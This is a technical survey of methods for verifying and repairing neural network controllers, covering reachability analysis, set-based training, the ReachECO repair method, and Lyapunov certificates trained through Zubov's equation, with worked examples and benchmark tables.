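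Shen and Chou's verifier took 0.2 seconds to compute reachable sets over 100 steps for six coupled drones with 72 state variables in total. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as large as those from 100,000 simulated runs. This tested the verifier and does not show that training works at that size. Shen and Chou also used the reachable sets in a planner for a real robot arm. The planner replanned about ten times a second as the arm pushed a T-shaped object to its goal. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate for the hardware.

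### Training on sets instead of points

Ordinary training evaluates a network at single states. Set-based training replaces each state with a small set around it, computes the set of possible outputs, and updates the weights using that whole set. For example, the controllers u = −x and u = −4x + 3 both output −1 at x = 1, so a loss evaluated only at that point is the same for both. For x in [0.9, 1.1], the first gives outputs in [−1.1, −0.9] and the second in [−1.4, −0.6]. A loss that penalises wide output sets is therefore lower for the first, whose smaller output sets also make later verification easier.

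COCKTAIL's robust distillation has a similar aim to set-based training, but it trains on one shifted state at a time, while a set covers every shift up to a given size. Set-based training can also take less computation than the method of Wu and colleagues, because its sets surround individual states and do not have to pass through many steps of the closed loop.

The 2026 verification competition included a controlled comparison of two neural controllers, one trained on points and the other on sets. Both were trained by reinforcement learning and have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. In the task, described by Sasaki and colleagues, a simulated robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and has to be within half a unit of the origin in each direction after six seconds. A square obstacle blocks the direct route. Four verification tools tried to prove the reach-avoid property, and the table gives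 their times in seconds.

| Tool | Trained on points | Trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 | 22.5 |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 |
| immrax | no result given | 32.6 |

CORA was 181 times faster on the network trained on sets than on the one trained on points, and CROWN-Reach was six times faster. Most of the speedup came from splitting the start set less. CORA had to split it repeatedly for the network trained on points, and CROWN-Reach cut it into 640 pieces for that network but only 25 for the network trained on sets. The immrax result is not quite comparable, because that tool assumes the controller acts continuously instead of every 0.2 seconds.

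CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for both networks, so the network trained on points is just as safe for this task. Set-based training only made the proof easier. However, the comparison involves only one network of each kind, and the set-trained network may have been easier to verify because it happened to steer further from the obstacle. Sasaki and colleagues give neither the rewards nor the training times, so it is unclear whether set-based training lowered the reward or took longer.

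### How well the learned model matches the system

Wu and colleagues prove safety for the network F, which they treat as an exact description of the system. F has only two layers of 6 to 16 neurons, even for the drone, which has 12 state variables. The proof doesn't bound the difference between F and the equations of motion it approximates. The test environments appear to use the same networks, so the perfect safety record over 500 steps is little evidence of safety under the original equations.

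Small errors in F can add up. The planar drone takes 50 steps a second. Suppose F's predicted change in velocity is off by 0.01 at every step, always in the same direction, and the controller does not correct for it. After one second, the velocity is off by 0.5 and the position by about 0.25, while the moving obstacles are only 0.1 wide. Feedback would normally remove part of this error, but the proof does not establish how much.

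When the equations are known, a learned model may not be necessary. The verifier that Chaudhury and colleagues use can bound sines and cosines directly, so they apply it to the equations of the wheeled robot. For systems without reliable equations, one can add a bounded error to the model at every step. Shen and Chou, whose guarantees also apply only to the learned dynamics, suggest estimating the bound with conformal prediction. This statistical method uses past errors to find a bound that holds with a chosen probability, so the guarantee would also be probabilistic.

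### After the last proved step

The planar drone's 50 proved steps cover one second of a ten-second episode, and the three-dimensional drone's 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. Even 0.3 seconds matters, because the lowest starting position is only 0.05 units above the ground. If the units are metres, a drone with its motors off would fall from there to the ground in about five steps. The moving obstacles hardly move in the time the proofs cover. The fastest obstacle in the planar drone's way moves about 0.03 units in one second, less than a third of its own width.

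A system proved safe for K steps can also end up in a state from which a crash is unavoidable. For the rest of the episode, the evidence of safety comes from simulation. It is strong for simulation evidence, since 10 million independent starts without a failure put the failure probability in the simulator below 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than one from an invariant set, but they chose a finite horizon because invariant sets have proved very hard to find for all but the simplest dynamics. Chaudhury and colleagues show one way to extend a finite horizon to an unlimited one. They add a loss term that penalises changes between successive boxes late in the run. In one test, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22, which makes the earlier box an invariant set. That earlier box was about 5.5 units long, while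 the goal region was one unit wide, so the robot provably stays near the goal region but may leave it.

Computing more steps becomes difficult even when training favours small sets. For a neural drone controller, Shen and Chou compared the volume of the computed set with that of a set obtained by dense sampling. The median ratio was 1.9 at the original horizon and 18.6 at five times that horizon. These medians exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the start set into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

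### What tight bounds cost in performance

The loss in performance is clearest in lane following, where the new controller's reward is 44% lower than the best baseline's, although all six baselines were already safe from at least 99.9% of the sampled starts. The reward at each step is e^(−d), where d is the distance from the ideal state, in the middle of the lane at the target speed. A constant distance of 0.85 would give the new controller's total reward, compared with 0.27 for the best baseline. The car has to stay within 0.7 of the middle of the lane, so speed probably accounts for much of the difference.

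On the other problems, the loss of reward is small or uncertain. The three-dimensional drone's reward is 16% below the best baseline's, but both rewards vary by more than 10 points between episodes, and the baseline is unsafe from almost 12% of the starting states. For the planar drone, the difference is under 3% in both versions. The car with moving obstacles has a higher reward than any baseline. Shen and Chou also found only a slight loss of accuracy when they trained for small reachable sets.

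## ReachECO: repairing a controller that fails verification

Unlike verification during training, ReachECO starts from a finished controller that has failed verification. It identifies which actions led to the failure, replaces them in small regions of the state space, and leaves the controller unchanged everywhere else. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues presented the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. The "ECO" in the name comes from "engineering change order", chip designers' term for a small correction to an existing circuit.

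### Why the last action is often not the faulty one

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. It can brake at up to 8 m/s², and its controller sets the acceleration once a second. When the obstacle is 44 metres away, the controller lets the car coast for a second and then brakes at the maximum rate.

| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Action |
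|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 20 | 25 | coast |
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 25 | brake fully |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 9 | brake fully |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | (collision) |

A verifier finds the collision in the third second, but by then no action could have prevented it. The mistake was to coast at the start. Braking at once would have left the car 28 metres away at 12 metres per second, with plenty of room to stop. After one second of coasting, the car is in the losing set, which contains all states from which failure is unavoidable. A repair method that considers only one step ahead needs this set in advance, but for many systems no algorithm can compute it exactly.

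An alternative is to retrain the controller. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) does this with data from a backup that takes over when danger is near. But correcting a controller for some starting states can make it worse for others, so *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) protects the starting states from which the controller already succeeds. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) corrects one counterexample at a time while preserving the safety guarantees the network already has.

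### A controller made of cells

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and apply one fixed action in each. The experiments use a type that *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) introduced for cheap, fast hardware. Such a controller compares each measurement with a list of thresholds. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 metres, every distance between 20 and 30 metres becomes the bits 1, 1, 0. Layers of small lookup tables then combine the bits. Each table reads six bits and outputs one, so it stores 2⁶ = 64 entries. The number of ones in the last layer determines the action.

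These tables have no slopes, but training can use approximate ones. The controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary networks on four of five simulated robots. On the fifth, the half-cheetah, they earned 7,500, while ordinary networks earned 11,500.

All states in a cell produce the same bits and therefore the same action, so the verifier doesn't have to over-approximate the network. Over-approximation comes only from the dynamics and the handling of boxes.

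The cells also make exact repairs possible. To recognise a distance between 20 and 30 metres, a circuit checks that the 20-metre bit is 1 and the 30-metre bit is 0, and it checks the other variables in the same way. If the state is in a repaired cell, the patch adds a stored correction to the count. Otherwise it adds zero, so the action is unchanged. The patch runs alongside the original circuit and adds no delay.

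### Searching backwards for a repair

ReachECO repeats these steps:

1. Compute the reachable set one control period at a time, as a collection of boxes that each lie in one cell.
2. Collect the boxes that fail. A box fails if the motion during the next period may touch the unsafe set, or if the period may end in the known part of the losing set.
3. For each failing box, look for an action with a safe continuation. Every box the system might enter next must also have a safe action, and so on up to the time of the failure.
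4. If there is none, go back to the box one period earlier and look for a continuation that is one step longer.
5. When every failure has a safe continuation, choose actions for the cells that satisfy all the requirements together.
6. Apply the changes and resume step 1 from the earliest point they affect.

In the example, the search begins at two seconds and works backward. It finds no fix at two seconds or one second, but braking at time zero works. ReachECO can also add the hopeless boxes it finds to the known losing set, so that later searches stop as soon as they reach them.

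Step 5 is necessary because a cell can have only one action. Suppose two failing boxes lie in the same cell. One is safe if the car steers left or brakes, the other if it steers right or brakes. ReachECO keeps all the safe options it has found, so a constraint solver can pick braking for both. If no choice of actions meets all the requirements, the search goes further back for some of them.

A continuation covers only the steps up to the original failure. After braking for one second, the car could coast for two more without a collision, but it would then be 4 metres from the obstacle and need 9 metres to stop. The forward analysis would detect this later and trigger another repair.

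### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem states that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the proved number of steps, including the motion between decisions. It assumes the computed sets contain everything the modelled system can do.

The proof extends to all time if the reachable set at one step lies inside the reachable set at the previous step. The earlier set is then invariant, and the verifier has already checked the motion between decisions from every state in it.

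ReachECO also provably terminates if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and the solver always finds a joint solution when one exists. In essence, each repair rules out the controller that just failed, and the number of controllers is finite. This gives no useful limit on the running time. The cruise controllers below have 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells, and with 12 options per cell the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits.

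The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO finds a controller that passes the verifier's checks if some choice of actions for the existing cells would pass them and the search includes those actions. ReachECO may still miss a safe controller that needs smaller cells, an action outside the search or a more precise verifier, so the answer "unknown" doesn't mean that repair is impossible. The repair it finds may not be the smallest possible, because the solver stops looking for a closer match to the original controller after 60 seconds.

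### Cruise control

In the first experiment, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The state consists of the distance and the relative speed, and the controller acts ten times a second. The car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so this is a test problem and not a realistic model of a car. The losing set consists of the states in which the car closes in at speed v from a distance of v²/200 metres or less.

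Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which collided in 12 to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five. In every case the reachable set stopped growing, so the proofs hold for all time. The proofs cover about 96% of the states within 100 metres from which an approaching car can still avoid a collision.

The mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. A collision subtracts 2,000 points. If it also ends the run early, the car misses nearly all the reward it would otherwise have earned, and avoiding collisions in a quarter of the runs would account for almost the whole increase.

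The comparison with other repair methods depends on whether they receive the losing set in advance.

| Method | Losing set given | Proved safe | Time (s) | States with a changed action (%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8.2 | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | yes | yes | 25 | 96.9 | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 | 47.8 | 0.036 |
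| Local patches (REASSURE), ReLU network | yes | no result | 88 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | yes | 19 | 12.6 | 0.057 |
| Fine-tuning on simulated runs (STLGym), ReLU network | no | no | 47 | 41.4 | 0.151 |

ReachECO was the fastest method and changed the action in far fewer states than fine-tuning did. But fine-tuning the ReLU network changed the actions by the same amount on average, because it made small changes in many states. The REASSURE patches changed the actions least, but the ReLU network was safer to begin with, and the available verifier could not handle the patched network.

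ReachECO was the only method to obtain a proof without the losing set, but it considered only full braking as a repair, so someone had to know beforehand that this was the right response. With 11 candidate actions, it succeeded only for distances up to 30 metres. This took 163 seconds, or 29 seconds when it learned the losing set along the way. For 100 metres it would have to search at least 11 steps ahead, and 11 actions over 11 steps give about 285 billion sequences.

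### Safe regions from logic

For cars, a losing set can come from a mathematical proof. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a logic for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It first proves that a set of rules keeps the car safe for ever if it starts in a state from which it can still stop. The rules always permit full braking, but permit coasting only if the car could still stop one control period later. In the example above, they forbid coasting at 44 metres, because the car would then have 24 metres left and need 25 to stop.

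A verifier then checks that the network satisfies the rules in every state of the safe region. This check involves only the network, so it needs no reachable sets and has no time horizon. One network violated the rules for about 3% of its inputs. After two rounds of retraining on those inputs, the only remaining violations were at distances below 8 centimetres and low relative speeds, where an emergency brake could take over.

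*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) extends the proof to a lead car that speeds up and brakes freely. The reaction time and braking force of the car behind may also vary within known limits. The paper uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that the rules prevent collisions on a single lane for all time. Someone has to find suitable rules and a safe region for each kind of system, which ReachECO tries to avoid.

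### Docking a spacecraft

The second experiment has four state variables, the position and velocity of a spacecraft in a plane. The spacecraft must reach a docking point without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. It starts 70 to 120 metres away along each axis, and the analysis runs for more than 850 one-second steps. Mitsch had written in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that over-approximation limits such analyses to a few seconds in practice. Controllers made of cells evidently allow much longer analyses, at least for these linear dynamics.

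ReachECO obtained a proof for all three controllers, in 15 to 65 minutes each. It changed five cells in one controller and none in another. The third had broken the speed limit in 24% of simulated runs, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total. That percentage understates the repair, because most of the almost 700 million cells play no part in the task. The patch nearly doubled the size of the third controller's circuit.

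### A controller that passed every test

In the third experiment, Car2D, a car must steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not rule out a failure at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of the repaired regions.

The controller may have had a rare fault that the tests missed. Tests have missed such faults in other controllers. For example, Teuber and colleagues trained a controller to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but their verifier found unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. Only rare sequences of gusts would expose these actions.

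Prebet and colleagues also simulated the failures. One of their networks had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but the verifier found 11,059 regions where it broke the safety rules. Simulations that started from one state in each region produced 8,713 crashes. In 40 of these cases, even full braking led to a crash, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused this error.

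Alternatively, the Car2D controller may have been safe and the verifier too conservative. For every tenth of a second, the verifier allows for the car moving at full speed in either direction along both axes, whatever its heading. At one metre per second, this adds 10 centimetres on every side. The verifier repeats a failed check with steps ten times finer, but some excess remains. Without a simulated crash from one of the failing boxes, we can't tell which explanation is right. The answer hardly matters for Car2D because the repair was tiny. A looser verifier would make ReachECO replace more safe actions, and at some point this would hurt performance.

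### Limits

The three test systems have only two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more variables the most important challenge. Deep searches take a lot of computation unless the user knows part of the losing set or a good evasive action. In the docking experiment, for example, a hand-designed backup controller supplied the candidate repairs. The team also had to derive the bounds on the motion separately for each system, and chose coarse ones that graphics processors can compute quickly. A very unsafe controller may need so many patches that the circuit becomes large. All three models assume exact measurements and no disturbances, so the proofs do not cover sensor noise or, in the cruise control task, a lead car that brakes.

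## Zubov's equation: training a stability certificate from the equations of motion

Most of the methods so far follow the system's states forward step by step. A certificate covers all time with a single check of every state, but someone has to find it first. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) trains a network as a Lyapunov function by making it satisfy a differential equation that contains the equations of motion. The exact solution of this equation determines the entire region of attraction. In three tests with two state variables, the verified networks covered 83 to 96% of that region.

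A network trained in this way is a physics-informed neural network. Suppose we want a network N(x) to approximate the function y with y' = −y and y(0) = 1. At thousands of sampled points, software computes the residual N'(x) + N(x), which is zero where the network satisfies the equation. The training loss is the average squared residual plus (N(0) − 1)² for the starting condition, so training doesn't require knowing the solution beforehand.

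### An equation for the whole region

The usual Lyapunov condition is an inequality, because it only requires the function to fall along every trajectory. Many functions satisfy it, and most of them prove convergence from just a small part of the region of attraction. The mathematician Vladimir Zubov replaced the inequality with an equation:

∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)).

Here ẋ = f(x) describes the closed loop, and the target state is x = 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which W changes along a trajectory. The designer chooses Ψ, which must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The squared distance from the target is one example. W is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 in the rest of the region, and approaches 1 at the region's edge.

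To see why the set where W is below 1 is exactly the region of attraction, let q = 1 − W. Along a trajectory, q grows at the rate Ψq. If W starts below 1, q starts positive, and it can never exceed 1 because W is never negative, so the integral of Ψ over all time must be finite. Away from the target, Ψ stays above some positive value, so the state must eventually come as close to the target as we like. Because the target is stable, the state converges to it.

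If the system does not converge from some state, Ψ does not decay to zero, and any positive q would grow past 1. So q must be 0 at that state, which makes W equal to 1. For a state in the region, the same calculation gives W(x) = 1 − e^(−C(x)), where C(x) is the total of Ψ over the trajectory from x.

Take f(x) = −x + x³. The system rests at −1, 0 and 1. It moves towards 0 from any state between −1 and 1, and away from 0 beyond them. With Ψ = 2x², the solution is W = x²:

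2x · (−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴ = −2x²(1 − x²).

W is below 1 for x in (−1, 1), which is the region of attraction. The accumulated cost C is 0.29 starting from x = 0.5, 1.66 from 0.9 and 3.92 from 0.99, and it grows without limit towards the edge of this region.

The choice of Ψ affects how easily a network can learn the solution. With Ψ = x², the solution for the same system is W = 1 − √(1 − x²), which becomes infinitely steep at the edge, x = ±1.

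### What a small training loss leaves open

Liu and colleagues sample 300,000 points from a box of states and average the squared residual over them. The constant function W = 1 also satisfies the equation everywhere, so the loss has a second term for known values, such as W = 0 at the target and W = 1 outside the region. An optional third term compares the network with values of W from simulated trajectories.

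A network can have a low loss without being a Lyapunov function. Suppose training on the example above produces W = x² + 0.01x instead of x². The residual is then −0.01x − 0.01x³, which is at most 0.02 in size between −1 and 1, and its average square is below 0.0001. Yet this W is negative between −0.01 and 0, and it rises as the state moves from −0.005 to the target. Sampling more points would not expose the fault, because the residual there is at most 0.00005 in size. The true W hardly changes near the target, so even a tiny error can make the learned W rise where it should fall.

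### Checking the network with an SMT solver

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any real numbers make a logical formula true. To prove a condition, one uses the solver to search for a state that violates it. If there is none, the condition holds everywhere. Liu and colleagues use the solver dReal, which combines branch and bound with interval arithmetic. dReal works to a set tolerance, so a state it reports as a violation may only come close to violating the condition, but its proofs that no violation exists are sound.

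For a trained network W and two levels c₁ < c₂, the solver has to prove three conditions:

1. Wherever W is between c₁ and c₂, it falls at a rate of at least some fixed ε > 0.
2. The set W ≤ c₁ lies inside a small region for which there is a separate proof of convergence.
3. The set W ≤ c₂ does not touch the edge of the box.

W then falls to c₁ in finite time along any trajectory that starts with W ≤ c₂, and the separate proof covers the trajectory from there. None of these conditions involves Zubov's equation, so the proof holds however badly the network solves it. A bad solution only makes the certified region smaller or empty.

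The separate proof is necessary because W stops falling at the target itself, where dReal's tolerance produces false violations. Near the target, the system is almost linear: f(x) = Ax + g(x), where g is small. For a stable linear part, a standard formula gives a matrix P such that xᵀPx falls at the rate ‖x‖² when g is ignored. With g included, it still falls throughout any set of the form xᵀPx ≤ c in which

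2‖P · Dg(x)‖ < 1,

where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. At the target, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1, which leaves the solver plenty of room.

In the example, P is ½ and g is x³, so the condition becomes 3x² < 1. This proves convergence for |x| below 0.577, and W = x² extends the proof from there almost to |x| = 1. The proof is difficult near the edge because the factor 1 − W makes W fall slowly there. W falls at a rate of 0.5 at W = 0.5 but only 0.02 at W = 0.99, where a network error slightly larger than 0.02 would cancel the decrease. The levels c₂ that Liu and colleagues could verify were between 0.64 and 0.90.

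The local argument fails for a system like ẋ = −x³, which converges to zero but has no linear part. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, handles many such systems by building a proved local Lyapunov function V into the network:

W(x) = tanh(V(x) · e^(N(x) − N(0))).

The exponent is zero at the target, so W behaves like V near it, whatever the weights of the network N. Training can therefore affect only how far the certificate extends.

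### The certified regions

Liu and colleagues compared their networks with sum-of-squares methods, the standard way to compute Lyapunov functions. These methods search for a polynomial Lyapunov function and prove that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials. This makes the search a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably, but it limits the method to polynomials. The comparison used polynomials of degree six and networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. All computations ran on a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor.

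| System | Region certified, network (%) | Region certified, sum of squares (%) | Training (s) | Verification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 1 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 494 | 973 |
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 3 | 85.1 | 70.9 | 502 | 442 |
| Two-machine power system | 82.5 | 18.5 | 473 | 3,375 |

A larger μ makes the oscillator's motion more abrupt. At μ = 1, the difference between the methods is too small to matter. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024), which presents the software for this method, reports 94.8% against 94.1% for the same system. The sum-of-squares method required a polynomial approximation of the sine in the power system, and raising the polynomial's degree did not seem to help. The large gap on the power system therefore shows the advantage of networks for non-polynomial systems.

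The evidence is thinner for larger systems. On a system with ten state variables, a quadratic function certified the largest possible ellipsoid, and a small network certified a smaller region. That network was trained on the usual inequality, so the example does not test Zubov's equation. The largest example has 20 variables and consists of ten weakly coupled oscillators, each with its own small network. Training took 7.6 hours and verification took 13 hours. Liu and colleagues show the certified regions for two of the ten oscillators, and both are larger than those from sum-of-squares methods.

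None of these systems contains a neural controller. The theory would still apply if f included one, but the solver would then have to analyse two networks at once.

Convergence alone does not ensure safety, so *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (Meng and Liu, 2025) combines Zubov's equation with a boundary condition on the safe set. A single verified network then certifies both convergence and safety.

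### Reading a controller off the certificate

The controller was fixed in the work so far, but *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2024) also derives it from the learned function. The paper considers systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where g now describes the effect of the control input u. A function V is a control Lyapunov function if, in every state except the target, some input makes V fall. Wherever the input affects V, a large enough input in the right direction makes V fall. The solver therefore doesn't have to search for an input and only has to check that V falls by itself in the states where ∇V · g = 0.

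To find such a function, they give every trajectory a cost that adds up penalties for distance from the target and for control effort. The value function V*(x), the lowest possible cost from x, satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation, a standard equation of optimal control. V* becomes infinite where no input can bring the system to the target, so they train a network on W = tanh(0.1V*), which is at most 1. As in Zubov's equation, the states with W below 1 are those from which the system can reach the target.

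Two formulas turn V into a controller. Take the unstable system ẋ = x + u with cost x² + u² per unit of time. The HJB equation is

x² + V'(x)·x − ¼V'(x)² = 0,

and its solution is V = 2.41x². The HJB formula u = −½V'(x) gives the optimal controller u = −2.41x. Sontag's formula works with any control Lyapunov function. With a = V'(x)·x and b = V'(x), it sets

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b,

which gives u = −5.93x. Both controllers bring the system to zero, but Sontag's costs 3.67x² in total, about half as much again as the optimum.

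The main test was a Van der Pol oscillator with a control input. The team computed optimal trajectories from 3,000 random starts between −4 and 4 in both variables, but their solver succeeded for only about half of them. They trained the network on the resulting costs and on the residual of the transformed HJB equation at 300,000 points from a larger box. The verified region was much larger than that of the best quadratic function. When the team compared training with and without the equation, only the network trained on both the data and the equation could extend to a box from −18 to 18.

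dReal proved that the closed loop with the HJB controller converges from every state with W ≤ 0.8317. The condition for a control Lyapunov function, which allows any input, held up to W = 0.8334, so the region proved for this controller is almost as large. The HJB controller also had a lower cost than Sontag's controller in a simulation from one starting state.

A quadratic function can sometimes replace a neural certificate. Earlier work had trained a network with 1,545 parameters as a local certificate for a pendulum. Liu and colleagues proved in 10 milliseconds that a quadratic function certifies stability for the same pendulum from every state. They also verified a quadratic function for a chain of six masses and springs, which has 12 state variables, in under a second.

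All these guarantees assume that the input can be as large as the formula requires. For ẋ = x + u, the certificate covers every state, but if the actuator is limited to |u| ≤ 1, no controller can bring the system back from x = 2, where x grows at a rate of at least 1. Liu and colleagues leave bounded inputs to future work. The controller also depends entirely on a certificate trained first, whereas *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains both together.

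### How accurate a learned solution is

Verification shows that a learned function is a valid certificate, but not how close it is to the true solution. The 2023 paper proves that W approaches the true solution as the errors in the equation and at the boundary shrink, but does not bound the error for a particular network. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) derives such bounds for two related equations.

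The first is the Lyapunov equation ∇V · f = −ω, where ω is a cost per unit of time. Its solution V(x) is the total cost of the trajectory from x. For a learned function V̂ with V̂(0) = 0, the residual is r = ∇V̂ · f + ω. Adding up r along a trajectory that converges to the target gives exactly the error at its start:

V(x) − V̂(x) = ∫ r dt.

If |r| ≤ εω in every state, the integral is at most ε times the total cost, so

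|V̂(x) − V(x)| ≤ εV(x).

With ε = 0.1 and V̂(x) = 5, the true value lies between 4.55 and 5.56. The bound must hold throughout an invariant set inside the region of attraction, so that no trajectory leaves the set where it applies. To prove only that V̂ is a Lyapunov function, r ≤ εω with ε below 1 is enough, because V̂ then falls at a rate of at least (1 − ε)ω.

The residual has to be small relative to ω. A trajectory takes infinitely long to reach the target, so even a tiny residual can add up to an infinite error if it fades too slowly. Liu gives an example for ẋ = −x in which the residual can be made arbitrarily small everywhere but fades only as 1/t, so its integral is infinite.

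For the HJB equation, suppose the residual is at most ε times the state's part of the cost on a set V̂ ≤ c that doesn't touch the edge of the domain, and V̂ is positive near the target. Then V̂ is within a fraction ε of the lowest possible cost V*. The controller from the HJB formula costs at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε) more than V*, which is 22% for ε = 0.1.

Near the target, r and ω both approach zero, which again makes the check difficult. Liu subtracts the network's value and slope at the target, which would remove the faulty 0.01x in the earlier example. The residual and its slope are then zero at the target, so a bound on the residual's second derivatives is enough to prove the inequality within a radius of 0.1. Outside that radius, the verifier α,β-CROWN checks the inequality directly.

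The tests used two pendulums with angle and speed between −1 and 1. With 400 hidden neurons, the proved ε was 0.000033 for the Lyapunov equation and 0.00022 for the HJB equation. The HJB figure means the controller's cost is within 0.05% of the optimum. Each check took about two minutes on a graphics processor. With 800 neurons, the bounds fell to 0.000018 and 0.00014, but the checks took 8 and 11 minutes. These are easy systems. The 2023 paper had already used a quadratic function to prove, in a millisecond, that the first pendulum is stable from every state.

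### Unknown or inexact equations

The method uses the equations of motion in both training and verification, so an error in them can invalidate the proof. Li and colleagues give a condition for discrete-time systems that allows for disturbances. If V falls by at least 10% per step without a disturbance, and a disturbance adds at most 0.5 to V, then the set V ≤ 5 is invariant, since 0.9 · 5 + 0.5 = 5. A system that starts in this set stays there but may not converge to the target.

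When the equations of motion are unknown, one can still train on measurements. Koike and Qian (2025), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Characterizing System Stability*, use recorded states and their rates of change in place of f in Zubov's equation. They fit a quadratic function, which makes the training problem convex but limits the estimated region of attraction to an ellipsoid. A solver cannot check this region without the equations of motion, so they estimate the ellipsoid's size by random sampling, which does not prove that the estimate is correct.

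### The cost of verification in higher dimensions

The number of boxes dReal has to check can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In the LyZNet tests, dReal failed to verify even a quadratic function for the ten-variable system within 12 hours, with each variable ranging from −10 to 10. After the software split the system into five pairs of variables and treated the connections between them as disturbances, verification took two seconds. The 20-variable example used the same kind of splitting. Systems with strong connections are harder to split because each part has to withstand larger disturbances.

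α,β-CROWN, which propagates bounds on graphics processors, is faster than dReal on some problems. In Liu's tests of anchored networks, dReal took 1,045 seconds on a model of two electrical machines and α,β-CROWN took 20. On a second system, dReal took 346 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 53. The tools ran on different hardware, which may account for part of the difference. For a network with ten state variables, Liu tested about a million random states and found no violation, but has no proof that none exists, and calls such systems challenging for both tools.

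α,β-CROWN is not always the faster choice either. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a verifier for shallow ReLU networks that uses the flat pieces such networks consist of. It verified a Lyapunov function with 80 neurons in 25 minutes, while α,β-CROWN had neither proved nor disproved any of the conditions after two hours.

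## Two-stage training of a controller and its Lyapunov function

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* trains a controller and its Lyapunov function together in two stages. The first stage trains both networks on a box of states that grows as the controller improves. The second searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition and retrains the networks on them. For systems with two to four state variables, the regions in which a verifier then proved stability were 2 to 330 times as large as those of the best earlier methods. For larger systems, the evidence comes mostly from searches and simulations.

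### Training on counterexamples

Counterexample-guided training uses a solver to find violations of the Lyapunov conditions that lie between the training samples. The solver searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions, that state is added to the training data, and the networks are retrained. This repeats until the solver finds no more violations. *Neural Lyapunov Control* used this method in 2019 with an SMT solver, but the solver could handle only simple controllers.

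In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained the controller together with a barrier function B, which must decrease wherever it equals zero. The loss penalises violations at sampled states, and an SMT solver then checks all states. If the check fails, training resumes with larger safety margins in the loss. They call this "verification-in-the-loop", although training uses only the solver's pass-or-fail result, not the states where the proof failed.

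In one test, a car had to stay within 5 units of a straight line. The first pair of networks failed the check, but the proof succeeded once the loss required B to fall there at a rate of at least 0.01 instead of just not rising. All five test systems had two or three state variables, and the proofs took between 5 seconds and 1.7 hours.

### Where the condition has to hold

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, removed the solver from the training loop. Instead, they started from random states and followed the gradient towards larger violations, which took little computation on a graphics processor. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN only after training.

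Yang and colleagues also introduced a weaker condition on V, which Li and colleagues use too. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a chosen box, then certified the largest set V < c that fits inside it. Under the weaker condition, only states with V below a level ρ need a successor that is still in the box and has a sufficiently lower V.

Suppose the system moves from x to 0.9x at each step, V is the squared distance from the target, and the box is the square from −1 to 1 in both variables. Every state in the square stays in it and V always falls, so the new condition certifies the whole square, which has an area of 4. The earlier approach certifies only the inscribed circle, which has an area of 3.14. In six dimensions, the inscribed ball fills 8% of the cube.

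For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the gradient search always found violations of the old condition, but the proof succeeded with the new one. Yang and colleagues also certified a quadrotor that has only six distance readings from a laser sensor. A third network estimates the state from these readings, and V depends on both the state and the estimation error. The proof for this system took 8.9 hours.

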